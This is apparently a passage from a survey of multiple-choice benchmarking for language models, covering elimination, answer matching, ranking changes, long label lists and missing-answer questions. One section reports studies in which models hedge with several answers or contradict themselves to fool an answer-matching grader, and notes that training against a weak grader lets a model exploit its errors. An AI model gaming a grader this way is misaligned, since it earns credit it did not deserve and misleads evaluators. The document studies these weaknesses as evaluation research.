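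Suppose a model has to find the number x that satisfies x³ + x = 68, and the options are 3, 4, 5 and 6. It can try each option in turn, which takes much less skill than solving a cubic equation. It can also eliminate 5 and 6, since 5³ is already 125, and then guess between the other two with a 50% chance of being right. Finally, a model that makes a mistake in solving the equation and gets 4.2 can choose 4, the nearest option. Without the options, its answer of 4.2 would have been marked wrong.

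*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports near misses of this kind in atmospheric science problems. When a model's own calculation was far off, the model often reached the same wrong value in its multiple-choice response and then picked the nearest option. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its value was not among the options.

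A model can also use the options to detect that it has made a mistake. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models write longer responses when given options. The models typically solve the question first, and if their result matches no option, they try again or check the options one by one.

Some of the help is legitimate, because options show what kind of answer the tester wants. "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" has at least two good answers, "Paris" and "France", but a list of four cities shows that the tester wants a city. If a model loses a point on such a question when the list is removed, the cause may be the ambiguity rather than a lack of knowledge.

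*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* also measures the effect of elimination by pooling the options of several questions, so that ruling out a question's own distractors no longer leaves only the correct answer. On QuALITY, a test on long passages, with five questions and 20 options at a time, the strongest of eleven models lost 3 points and the two that lost most, both among the weakest, lost 24. The longer list did not cause the drop, because every model scored at least as well as on the ordinary test when the wrong options were replaced by correct answers to questions about other passages. Weaker models apparently relied more on elimination, while the strongest usually recognised the right answer.

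### Separating guesses from other help

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, ranging from school science to competition mathematics and economics. They wanted to know how much the options help a model beyond letting it guess. Their measure of this, which they call exploitation, is

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

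where k is the number of options, A_MC is the accuracy with options, and A_FT is the accuracy without them. The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged:

E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

The part in square brackets is the earlier formula for blind guessing, with A_FT as the share of answers the model knows. E is the real score minus the result of that formula.

Suppose a model scores 80% with four options and 60% without them. Then E = (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Blind guessing on the 40% of questions that the model can't answer without the options accounts for 10 points of the 20-point gap, and the other 10 come from some other use of the options.

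The name "exploitation" is slightly loaded, since E also rises when the options merely clarify a vague question. Raman and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping questions that were unfinished sentences or contained phrases such as "Which of the following". This left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro.

A script, rather than a second model, graded the free responses. It accepted a number if it equaled the correct answer after rounding, and a formula if it was algebraically equivalent to the correct one. The comparison with free text therefore covers only questions whose answers a script can check. It may also exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the script could reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

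Even so, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. The gap was even larger for reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before answering. Nearly all of them scored above 90% with options. Almost every model's score with options was higher than its free-text score plus the expected gain from guessing, so guessing alone could not explain the difference.

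E can be misleading when comparing strong models. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without options, so even a perfect score on four-option questions would give it an E of only 0.17. A weaker model has more room to gain from the options, so a low E may just mean that a model answers most questions correctly without them.

When reasoning models answered a question correctly only with options, the correct choice was the one closest to the wrong answer they had given without options about 23% of the time. For two small Gemma 3 models, the figure was above 80%. Picking the closest option therefore explains much of the benefit for some small models, but reasoning models must mostly have used the options in other ways.

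### Reasoning before seeing the options

Raman and colleagues also tried a two-stage procedure. The model first writes out its solution without seeing the options, then receives them and must immediately give a single letter. It can match its answer to an option, but it can't test each option or eliminate implausible ones in writing.

The main finding was that multiple choice remained a good proxy for free-text performance when models reasoned only before seeing the options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above their free-text results. All but one of the models tested with the two-stage procedure did better when they had the options from the start, even after subtracting the gain from the options alone.

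In the second stage, some models chose the wrong letter after writing the correct answer. The reported rate ranged from 0.8% for Llama 3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. To avoid penalising models for these errors, Raman and colleagues counted an answer as correct if either the free response or the letter was correct. This is reasonable for measuring knowledge, but it means the two-stage score can never be lower than the free-text score.

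A more serious limitation is that most reasoning models can't take this test properly, because they always reason before answering and so get another chance to work through the options in the second stage. Qwen3 was an exception because its reasoning can be turned off, and it gained more from seeing the options early than any of the ordinary models did. Reasoning models therefore seem to need this procedure, which best preserves the proxy, more than ordinary models do.

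### Grading free responses by answer matching

A script can check a number, but it can't easily check whether "the heart's lower left chamber" means the same as "left ventricle". Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second model receives the question, the free response and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. This is usually easier than grading without a reference, since the second model doesn't have to solve the question itself.

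They first tested it on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, because a program can grade these answers by rule. They used responses from Qwen2.5 7B and measured how well each method agreed with the rule-based grades. Their measure, Scott's π, corrects for agreement by chance:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

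| Method | Agreement with rule-based grades (π) |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 grading without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Answer matching with DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |

The large gap between 0.26 and 0.97 reflects both grading accuracy and differences in how the model performs. Answer matching and the rule-based program grade the same free response, so they disagree only when one of them makes a grading error, and the 0.97 shows that answer matching is accurate. A multiple-choice answer is a separate attempt at the question, on which the model itself may do better or worse. The 0.26 shows that choosing an answer and producing one often lead to different results.

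In 85% of the disagreements, the multiple-choice answer was right and the free response was wrong. A consistent difference in scores between the two formats can lower π considerably by itself. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly in free text, and gets the same 50 plus 30 others right with options. The two results agree on 70 questions. By chance they would agree on 54.5, since the average share of correct answers is 0.65 and 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. Then π = (0.70 − 0.545) / 0.455, or about 0.34, even though the model got every question right with options that it got right without them.

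A score can also be roughly right overall even when credit often goes to the wrong questions. When the model judged each option separately, its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43.

People graded free responses from four leading models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These human graders could search the web and use calculators, and they spent more than a minute per response on average. Answer matching agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other, even when the small model Qwen3 4B did the matching. Multiple choice and grading without a reference both agreed with them less. When leading models graded without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong responses marked as correct.

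Across 17 models, testing with answer matching cost about the same in total as testing with multiple choice, or less, because the models' free-form responses were shorter and checking them cost little.

Answer matching only works for questions with one correct answer that the reference states clearly. More than half of the benchmark's questions failed this requirement, and those that remained were more often from science and technology, so a drop in accuracy on them may not be typical of the whole benchmark. Answer matching also doesn't suit translation or summarization, where good answers can differ widely.

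### Can a model fool the grader?

Chandak and colleagues did not test whether models could get credit by giving vague answers or several answers at once. They suggested reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that a model that did well only under answer matching would look suspicious.

*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested three simple tricks on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Two models wrote unnecessarily long answers, gave several possible answers when unsure, or put the correct answer first and contradicted it later. Four models then graded the responses. The tricks mostly lowered scores. One grader, for example, would not match a vague answer about how a spectrum shifts to a reference that gave the exact factor.

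Yes/no grading seems safer than partial credit when a model gives several answers. When graders had to say "correct" or "incorrect", giving several answers turned a wrong result into a right one on at most 9.4% of GPQA questions. When graders could give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, it raised the score on up to 48.9% of questions. Part of this difference arises because even a tiny increase on the scale counted as a success. But for answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the average score also rose slightly in seven of eight combinations of grader and question type.

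Scores also depended on the grader. Gemma 2 2B gave much higher scores than the other graders on GPQA, and on some groups of questions it accepted every answer. A small grader can work well, as Qwen3 1.7B did on MATH, but a tester needs to check it against human or rule-based grades first.

These tests used fixed instructions and did not let the models learn which answers a grader accepts. Training against a small grader that compares answers with a reference is riskier, because a model can learn to exploit the grader's errors, as Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*

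### Do models keep the same ranking?

Multiple choice can overstate every score and still rank models correctly, unless a leading model loses its whole lead when the options are removed.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested the effect of removing the options on six chatbots that could search the web. They took one day's questions about BBC news in six languages and asked each question with five options and again without them, which produced 850 pairs of answers. Three language models graded the free responses against the correct answers, and all three agreed on 94.7% of the responses.

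Ran and colleagues compared six models on 670 calculation problems with four options. Without the options, a model had to write a program that computed an answer within 5% of the correct one. For questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compares multiple-choice rankings with rankings based on free responses. The results conflict:

| Source | Questions | Fall without options | Effect on ranking |
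|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | Recent news | 11 to 22 points | None |
| Ran and colleagues | Atmospheric science calculations | 30 to 45 points | One of 15 pairs changed order |
| Chandak and colleagues | GPQA Diamond, filtered | More than 20 points | Several significant changes |
| *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* | Images | Varied by model | Rank correlation from 0.09 to 0.67, depending on the dataset |

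On the news questions, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on the grader. With five options, this gives an E of about 0.10, so guessing explains roughly 6 of the 16 or 17 points. The strongest models lost the least. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points and Grok 4 lost 13, while GPT-4o mini lost 22, so removing the options widened the gap between strong and weak models. The ranking was the same under all three graders. This is good evidence for these six models, though Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 of the 150 questions the others answered, and six quite different models are more likely to keep their ranking than many similar ones.

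On the calculation problems, removing the options reversed the order of two models. DeepSeek-V4-flash fell from 88.1% to 43.3%, while GPT-5.5 fell from 80.1% to 49.6%, so DeepSeek went from 8 points ahead to 6.3 points behind. The other models kept their order.

Ran and colleagues checked several other explanations for the overall fall. When they corrected for guessing and accepted answers within 20%, a gap of 20 to 39 points remained, and removing problems with faulty answer keys reduced it to 12 to 27. These figures aren't directly comparable with E, which equals their corrected gap multiplied by (k − 1)/k, or 0.75 with four options. Having to write a program probably made the task harder for the weakest models. It made little difference to the stronger ones, whose scores with programs were within about 3 points of their scores with written calculations on another set of problems.

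Chandak and colleagues found more changes in ranking among their larger group of models. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's output fell considerably when they had to answer without options. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among those that rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies optimise such commercial models for conversation, which would help them with free responses.

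Pooling the options gives similar results without free-text grading. The rank correlation between ordinary and pooled tests was 0.87 to 0.97 on four text benchmarks, but only 0.65 to 0.82 on benchmarks with images and video. On QuALITY, gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points on the ordinary test but trailed it by 2.1 points when the options were pooled.

These results support using multiple choice to separate clearly stronger models from clearly weaker ones on text questions, but not to choose between two models a few points apart for a job that requires written answers. On image questions, the multiple-choice ranking was almost unrelated to the free-response ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.09.

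### When free responses score higher

Options don't always raise scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that five models scored 9.2 points higher with options on MMLU, but between 3.3 and 9.2 points lower with them on BBQ, a test of social bias. The lower BBQ scores came partly from questions whose correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. The models' scores also differed by 6.7 points with options and only 2.5 without them, so multiple choice exaggerated their differences in this case.

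*LongAudioSpan* (2026) reports both effects within one test of audio comprehension. Five commercial models answered each question in both formats, and graders scored the free responses on a scale. Leaving out answers of middling quality, the results were:

| | Free response passed | Free response failed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice correct | 21% | 19% |
| Multiple choice wrong | 6% | 15% |

The remaining 39% of the answers were in the middle. Models were about three times as likely to succeed only with the options as to succeed only without them. But on one question where models did better without the options, all five gave the right summary in their own words, and four then chose a more dramatic distractor over it.

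Overall, a correct choice was weak evidence of a good free response to the same question. Between a random item answered correctly in multiple-choice form and a random item answered wrongly, the correct one had the better free response only 65% of the time, where chance would be 50%. This doesn't contradict the stable rankings on news questions, because errors on individual questions can still average out over a whole test. It matters more for judging whether a particular answer can be trusted.

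### Training on multiple choice alone

A model's training can also widen the gap between formats. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They made three wordings of each and counted a format as solved if the model got at least two of them right. They then trained GLM4 9B on different mixtures:

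| Training | Multiple choice | Open questions | Solved in all four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all formats, chosen at random | 51.6% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| All questions in all formats | 52.7% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

The training runs in the second and third rows used the same number of examples. Multiple-choice training raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but did not improve the score on open questions. Mixed training raised both. Two models with the same knowledge could therefore rank differently on a multiple-choice test only because one had been trained more on the format.

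Some of the inconsistency between formats probably reflects lucky guesses, not knowledge that the model failed to use elsewhere. The untrained model solved 76.7% of the questions in at least one format, but random guessing would solve the true/false version of about half of them. People checking a sample of the rewritten questions also found that about 8% did not clearly preserve the original answer. Neither problem explains why multiple-choice training left the open score unchanged, because that score comes from the same questions before and after training.

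Larger models were more consistent even without this training. GLM4 32B solved 26.0% of questions in all four formats, more than the 9B version did after training on every format. Mixed training raised the 32B model's share to 31.1%.

### Does the format match the job?

Balepur and colleagues argue that multiple choice should not be the standard format for testing language models, because so few requests to ChatGPT ask it to judge given answers. The format tests validation, the ability to judge such answers, rather than generation, such as writing code or explanations. Models that validate well might also generate well, but they don't always, and the large gaps between scores with and without options on calculation problems support the objection.

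They also object that a single correct answer is a poor fit for subjective questions. They cite a study of commonsense tests in which people rated a distractor as the most plausible option more than 20% of the time. Free responses alone would not solve this, because a grader with one reference answer could reject the same reasonable alternatives.

They propose two replacements that stay close to existing tests. The first asks for a short answer without options, much like the free responses above. The second keeps the options but requires the model to explain its choice, so that a grader can find weak reasoning behind a correct answer or give partial credit when a good argument supports a wrong one. They would still use ordinary multiple choice when the task is to compare given answers, such as ranking search results.

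Classification is one such task, so removing the options would make the test less like the real work. A manufacturer that sorts comments about washing machines into "drum", "door", "electronics" and "hose" needs one of those four labels for each comment. If a model without the list describes a comment as "water damage", the description may be accurate, but the manufacturer still has to work out which label it matches.

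A model that rules out "drum", "electronics" and "hose" and settles on "door" in a test can do the same in everyday use, because the list of labels will still be there. When a comment fits no label exactly, the manufacturer often wants the closest one. A fall in accuracy without options therefore doesn't by itself count against multiple choice as a proxy for classification.

This defence depends on the test using the labels of the real task. A high MMLU score may come partly from eliminating distractors written for a single question, and the manufacturer's labels include no such distractors. If the model is meant to explain in its own words what customers are complaining about, the free-response score is more relevant.

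## What changes when the list of options is long or lacks the right answer?

Most multiple-choice tests for language models have between two and ten options, one of which is correct. Real classification tasks often have many more. A bank may sort customer messages into 77 intents, and a hospital may choose among hundreds of diagnoses. Some of the texts they receive fit none of the labels.

### Why exams need only three options

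In 2005 the educational researcher Michael Rodriguez combined the results of 27 articles on how many options an exam question should have. Rodriguez (2014) reports that, on average, going from five or four options to three had little or no effect on how hard the questions were, how well they separated strong from weak pupils, or how reliable the scores were. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes his practical argument for three, that in most cases only three options are feasible. A writer can usually think of two plausible distractors, and a fourth option that nobody would pick adds reading time but no difficulty.

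This advice may not carry over to classification. A label set contains 77 intents because each one applies to some messages, so the tester can't shorten the list without changing the task. Most labels are obviously wrong for a given message, but a few are easy to confuse with the right one, and these differ from one message to the next.

Even a moderate increase in the number of options can lower a language model's accuracy. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, compared five options with eleven on 300 school mathematics problems and 300 small logic puzzles. When the options always included the correct answer, moving to the longer list made no difference to GPT-4o's score on the mathematics and lowered its score on the puzzles by 3 points. The small model Gemma 7B lost 22 points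 on the mathematics and 26 on the puzzles.

### Lists of up to 640 candidates

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, tested much longer lists, from 5 to 160 candidates with exactly one right answer. The tasks included finding the passage that helps answer a question and choosing a diagnosis from a medical record. Accuracy fell on every task as the list grew:

| Model and task | 5 candidates | 160 candidates |
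|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, passages | 88.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, passages | 95.3% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3 30B, passages | 99.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4, diagnoses | 98.5% | 77.5% |

With 640 diagnoses, GPT-5.4 scored 49.0% and the three open models scored between about 0% and 9%. Lucky guesses explain little of the decline, since they account for only about one point of Llama's 95.3% under the formula for blind guessing. On the passages, the three models kept their order, but Qwen3's lead over Llama grew from 4 points to 29. A test with five options would therefore rank these models correctly for a job with 160 candidates, but it would badly understate the difference between them.

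The number of candidates seems to affect accuracy in its own right, apart from the length of the prompt. A list of 160 diagnoses makes a prompt of more than 18,000 tokens. To test the effect of length alone, Lin and colleagues kept the list the same and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. Average accuracy on the passages barely changed or even rose. On the diagnoses it fell by 2.5 to 6.5 points, depending on the model, far less than it fell with a longer list. The added text was one short, neutral paragraph repeated many times, which a model can probably ignore more easily than a plausible diagnosis. But making the distractors themselves longer didn't consistently reproduce the decline either.

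Lin and colleagues then looked at the margin, the log-probability of the right answer's number minus that of the strongest distractor's number. As the list grew, the right answer's score fell sharply while the distractors' scores stayed fairly stable. For Llama, the average margin per token on the passages shrank from 0.57 with five candidates to −0.10 with 160, so the strongest distractor was slightly ahead on average.

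Long lists also made models favor early options more. With 160 diagnoses, the open models chose between 46% and 81% of their answers from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were evenly spread. The preference persisted when the numbering ran backwards, so it came mainly from position, whereas the bias in four-option exams came mostly from the letters. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues identified the strongest distractor and then inserted the right answer at different places. The later the right answer appeared, the more often the model still preferred the distractor.

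Comparing the candidates in stages, as in a knockout tournament, raised Llama's accuracy with 160 candidates by about 20 points on both passages and diagnoses. The model picks a winner from each small group, and the winners go on to the next round. In groups of ten, 160 candidates require the model to read the text 16 + 2 + 1 = 19 times, but it reads only 178 options in total because most candidates appear once. Combining Llama's answers over shuffled lists helped about as much as the tournament. Asking it to reason step by step also raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell as the list grew.

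### A law for the number of options

MMLU-Pro can't be used to predict how much accuracy will fall when labels are added, because it introduced extra options and harder questions together. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, therefore kept the texts the same and changed only the list of labels. They tested Laya, the small open decision model, and their own further-trained version of it.

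Their law uses the logit of an accuracy p, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose first that all K − 1 distractors are equally tempting. In a softmax, the odds of the right answer against all of them together are its odds against one of them, divided by K − 1. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction of ln(K − 1). Real distractors are not equally tempting, and an extra one is often too far from the text to compete, so Khan and colleagues let the data decide how much each should count:

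logit(p_K) = logit(p₂) − c ln(K − 1)

Here p_K is the accuracy with K options, p₂ is the accuracy with two, and c is the rate of decline. A c of 1 corresponds to equally tempting distractors, and a c of 0 means extra options do not lower accuracy.

Take a model with 95% accuracy on two options and a c of 0.8. Its starting logit is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944. With four options, this falls to 2.944 − 0.8 × 1.099 = 2.065, and with ten to 2.944 − 0.8 × 2.197 = 1.187. Converting back to accuracies gives:

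| Options | Predicted accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The last column also falls, because a longer list gives the model more chances to prefer a wrong answer, and the correction for guessing can't remove this effect. Scores from tests with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable, even after correction.

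Khan and colleagues used nested lists, in which each longer list contained all the options of the shorter ones. The labels were 12 topics of support tickets and 12 kinds of request to a personnel department, which they also combined into a pool of 24. The fitted values of c ranged from 0.68 to 0.88. When they fitted the law on lists of up to six options, it predicted accuracy with 7 to 12 options to within 0.6 points on average, and with 16 to 24 options to within 1.2 points. Using the rate c from support tickets and only the two-option accuracy on personnel requests, they also predicted the remaining accuracies on personnel requests to within 0.7 points.

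Khan and colleagues tested only one model family, on messages that a language model wrote and labelled. They dropped the messages on which its two labelling passes disagreed, so the rest are probably clearer than real mail. The law also failed on a pool of 35 labels drawn from five label sets, where its predictions for more than 12 options were off by 5 to 11 points. Even with the c from support tickets, the law predicted 64% accuracy for the further-trained model at 35 options, but the measured accuracy was 54%.

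Long lists can also exceed a software limit. By default, Laya reserves 192 tokens for the question and all the options together, and cuts whatever doesn't fit. On 24-option questions with long options, both versions scored 4 to 5%, about chance. Increasing the limit to 768 tokens raised the further-trained version's score to 38%.

One strong rival to the right label does more harm than many weak ones. Khan and colleagues also asked Laya to compare the right label with each wrong label separately. The strength of the strongest rival predicted which long questions Laya would get wrong (AUC 0.83 to 0.96) better than the number of rivals that beat the right label did (AUC 0.75 to 0.84). Before adding a label, checking how easily a model confuses it with the existing ones is therefore more useful than counting them.

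### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Adding options to a list can also change the probabilities of those already on it. In choice theory, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available. If a model assigns "door" twice the probability of "hose" for a complaint about a washing machine, it should still do so after "price" is added to the list.

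A model that scores each option separately and then applies a softmax satisfies IIA automatically, since

P(A) / P(B) = exp(s_A) / exp(s_B)

and no other option's score appears on the right. If the model reads all the options together, however, adding C can change s_A and s_B themselves.

Violating independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) isn't always a mistake. In a standard example, a traveller is equally likely to take the car or a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. If the traveller finds red and blue buses equally attractive, IIA implies a probability of one third for each of the three options. The probability of taking the car therefore falls from one half to one third, even though only the colour of some buses has changed. A sensible traveller would keep taking the car half the time and split the other half between the red and blue buses.

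Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev with 299,463 calls after fixing their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They used banking messages, requests to a digital assistant, and news items. For each text, they compared the right label with the strongest wrong label, then added a third option that was unrelated, randomly chosen, similar to one of the two labels, or a paraphrase of the wrong one. They measured shifts in the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities. They did this only for texts where both labels had a probability of at least 5%, which was roughly one text in four.

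Every kind of added option changed the odds. On the banking messages and assistant requests, the typical shift in log-odds was between 0.20 and 0.52, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for random variation between identical calls. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability had a measurable effect. The shift grew with the length of the list, reaching about 1 at 255 options when the extra labels came from unrelated subjects. A shift of 0.3 would move a probability of 0.70 to 0.63 or 0.76, depending on its direction, and a shift of 1 would move it to 0.46 or 0.86.

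The paraphrases resemble the painted buses. Without the paraphrase, Jev gave the right label an average probability of 0.656. Under IIA, a perfect duplicate of the wrong label would have reduced this to about 0.49, but the average fell only to 0.640. Most of the paraphrase's probability came from the label it duplicated, as it should, but the split was uneven, with the paraphrase getting only about a third of the pair's total. Jev therefore handled duplicates better than a model that follows IIA would, but it did not treat them as fully equivalent.

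Obeying IIA can even hurt accuracy. Kev-4B, an open model that scores each option separately, kept the odds almost constant. But on the texts where both labels were in contention, its accuracy fell from 74.7% with two options to 57.8% with 255, while Jev's fell from 72.9% to 62.7%.

Across all texts, Jev's choices were much steadier than its probabilities. Adding one option changed the top choice in 5 to 6% of banking messages, or 15% when the added option was a paraphrase. Going from 2 options to 255 lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4% when the added labels were unrelated to the task. When Rajput and colleagues added the task's own labels before any unrelated ones, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 83.9%. Since the strongest rival was on every list, these small losses support the view that long lists do harm mostly by adding a close rival. However, the two main labels always came first, so any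 preference for early options would have protected them.

### What an option's probability describes

A probability of 0.9 for "complaint" therefore depends on the list of options as well as the text. Suppose a manufacturer has a person check every comment whose top label gets less than 0.8, a threshold it chose using four labels. If it adds ten more labels and keeps the threshold, the share of comments that get checked and the share of errors that get through may both change. Rajput and colleagues advise choosing thresholds again whenever the list changes.

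Khan and colleagues found similar evidence when they combined Laya's answers to two-option questions to predict its behaviour on the full list of options. The predicted accuracy was within 4.7 points of the actual accuracy, but the predicted probability of the right label was off by 9 to 23 points on average.

When several options are correct, the probabilities are misleading even if the list is sensible. Munot (*When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, 2026) asked three decision models who was older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin, and told them to choose every passage that supported the answer. Two of the ten passages were necessary because each gave one player's birth date. One model, Jev, gave 0.93 to the passage about Rubin and 0.07 to the one about Sharapova, and the other two models' probabilities were similarly lopsided. The probabilities had to add up to 1, but the models could have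 given each passage 0.5.

Differences in relevance can't explain all of this. Munot also gave the models five identical copies of a correct option, which should each receive 0.2. The average gap between the copies' highest and lowest probabilities was 17 to 26 points for Jev and 37 to 79 points for Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. A low probability can mean that the option is wrong, or only that the model gave more of the probability to another correct option.

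Asking a separate yes/no question about each option removes most of the score's dependence on the rest of the list. In the Jev study, adding options hardly changed these scores. But when Rajput and colleagues took the option with the highest probability of "yes" as the answer, accuracy was 8.7 points lower than when Jev chose from the same list in the ordinary way. They suggest using the ordinary multiple-choice question to pick an answer and the yes/no questions to get scores to compare across lists.

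### Removing the right answer

All these experiments rely on the closed-list assumption that the right answer is among the options. Exam writers guarantee this, but incoming mail may include messages that fit none of the listed categories.

In *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024), Xu and colleagues tested what models do when the right answer is removed from the list of options. They used 1,000 MCTest questions about children's stories, 1,000 banking messages with 77 possible intents, and a new test in which the model picks the missing equation in a research paper from four candidates. To let the models reject every candidate answer, they either included "none-of-them" as an option or instructed the models to write it if no option was correct.

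| Task and model | Right answer present | Deleted, "none" as an option | Deleted, "none" in the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, GPT-4o | 98.7% | 80.2% | 80.4% |
| Stories, Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 49.8% | 62.2% |
| Stories, people | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Banking intents, GPT-4o | 69.4% | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Banking intents, Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Equations, GPT-4o | 44.7% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
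| Equations, Claude 3 Opus | 55.4% | 8.7% | 9.1% |

On the stories, the models did nearly as well as people when the right answer was listed but fell well behind when it was missing. With no hint that the list might be faulty, people averaged 93%, either by rejecting the options or by giving the right answer themselves, while GPT-4o scored 41.3%. The human figures come from only four people and 100 questions, but the gap is too large for the small sample to explain.

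The near-zero results on banking intents are harder to interpret. With 76 labels left, a neighbouring intent may describe the message nearly as well as the deleted one. A bank might also prefer the nearest label to none, and there is no human score for comparison. The models almost never rejected a long list, but some of their choices may have been reasonable.

A high rate of "none" answers isn't necessarily a good sign either. On the equations, Llama 3 8B chose "none-of-them" 38.9% of the time when the right equation was missing, more often than it chose the right equation when there was one (30.3%). When Xu and colleagues replaced a wrong equation with "none-of-them" and left the right one in the list, Llama's accuracy halved to 15.3%. The model apparently tended to choose "none-of-them" whether or not it was correct.

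### "None of the above" in exams

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on MMLU with 28 models. They first excluded questions on which deleting the correct answer would make another option acceptable. For example, one question asks what to call an unborn animal that has developed its basic structure. If "fetus" is missing, "embryo" becomes a reasonable answer.

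When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, scores typically fell by 30 to 50%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. Scores fell least in mathematics, where a model can calculate the result and check it against the options, and most in subjects such as business ethics, where it has to judge how good each option is. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer, the models' ranking was almost the same as on the original test.

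People also do worse when "none of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on such questions. The people who read the children's stories didn't have this trouble, probably because they were certain of the answer and could see that it was missing. Part of the models' drop in score may therefore reflect ordinary uncertainty about the subject.

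To set that uncertainty aside, Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly every time in several runs. They used 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro and removed the right option. They instructed the models to abstain if no option was valid and warned that a wrong choice would lose a point.

| Model | Accuracy with the right option | Chose a wrong option after its removal | The same, on reliably solved questions |
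|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The values in the last two columns are similar, so lack of knowledge explains few of the wrong choices. Some may instead come from assuming that the list contains the right answer, since a model that finds its result missing may treat its calculation, rather than the list, as wrong. The effect of the instructions supports this explanation. When the instructions mentioned only the penalty, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it reliably solved. Telling it to abstain when no option was valid reduced this to 9.1%. Changing the size of the penalty made almost no difference.

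Even newer models still often choose a wrong option outside mathematics. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini did so on 42.2% of those it had reliably solved, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. The comparison is rough because the two sets also differ in the number of options. Rates also vary widely between models. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, eleven models could answer "none" after the right option was removed, and they chose a wrong option between 12% and 97.5% of the time.

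A model can correctly choose "none" without knowing the missing answer, because any wrong result that isn't on the list leads to the same choice. On Song and colleagues' logic puzzles, where this option was worded "Something else", GPT-4o correctly chose it 83.7% of the time, but all its reasoning steps were right in only 41.8% of cases. Weaker models often failed to choose it when it was correct. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 scored 83.7% when "Something else" was never the answer and 16.7% when it always was, often because it picked the number closest to its own result.

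In their test, Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". It replaced the right answer in 1/k of the questions, where k is the number of options, and a wrong answer in the rest. With four options, it is right a quarter of the time, so always choosing it scores no better than guessing, and never choosing it loses a quarter of the marks. The replacement also reduced how much models gained by working backwards from the options.

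### Texts outside the label set

In classification, identifying inputs that fit none of the options is called out-of-scope detection. For example, a bank's chatbot with 77 intents should assign none of them to a question about the weather.

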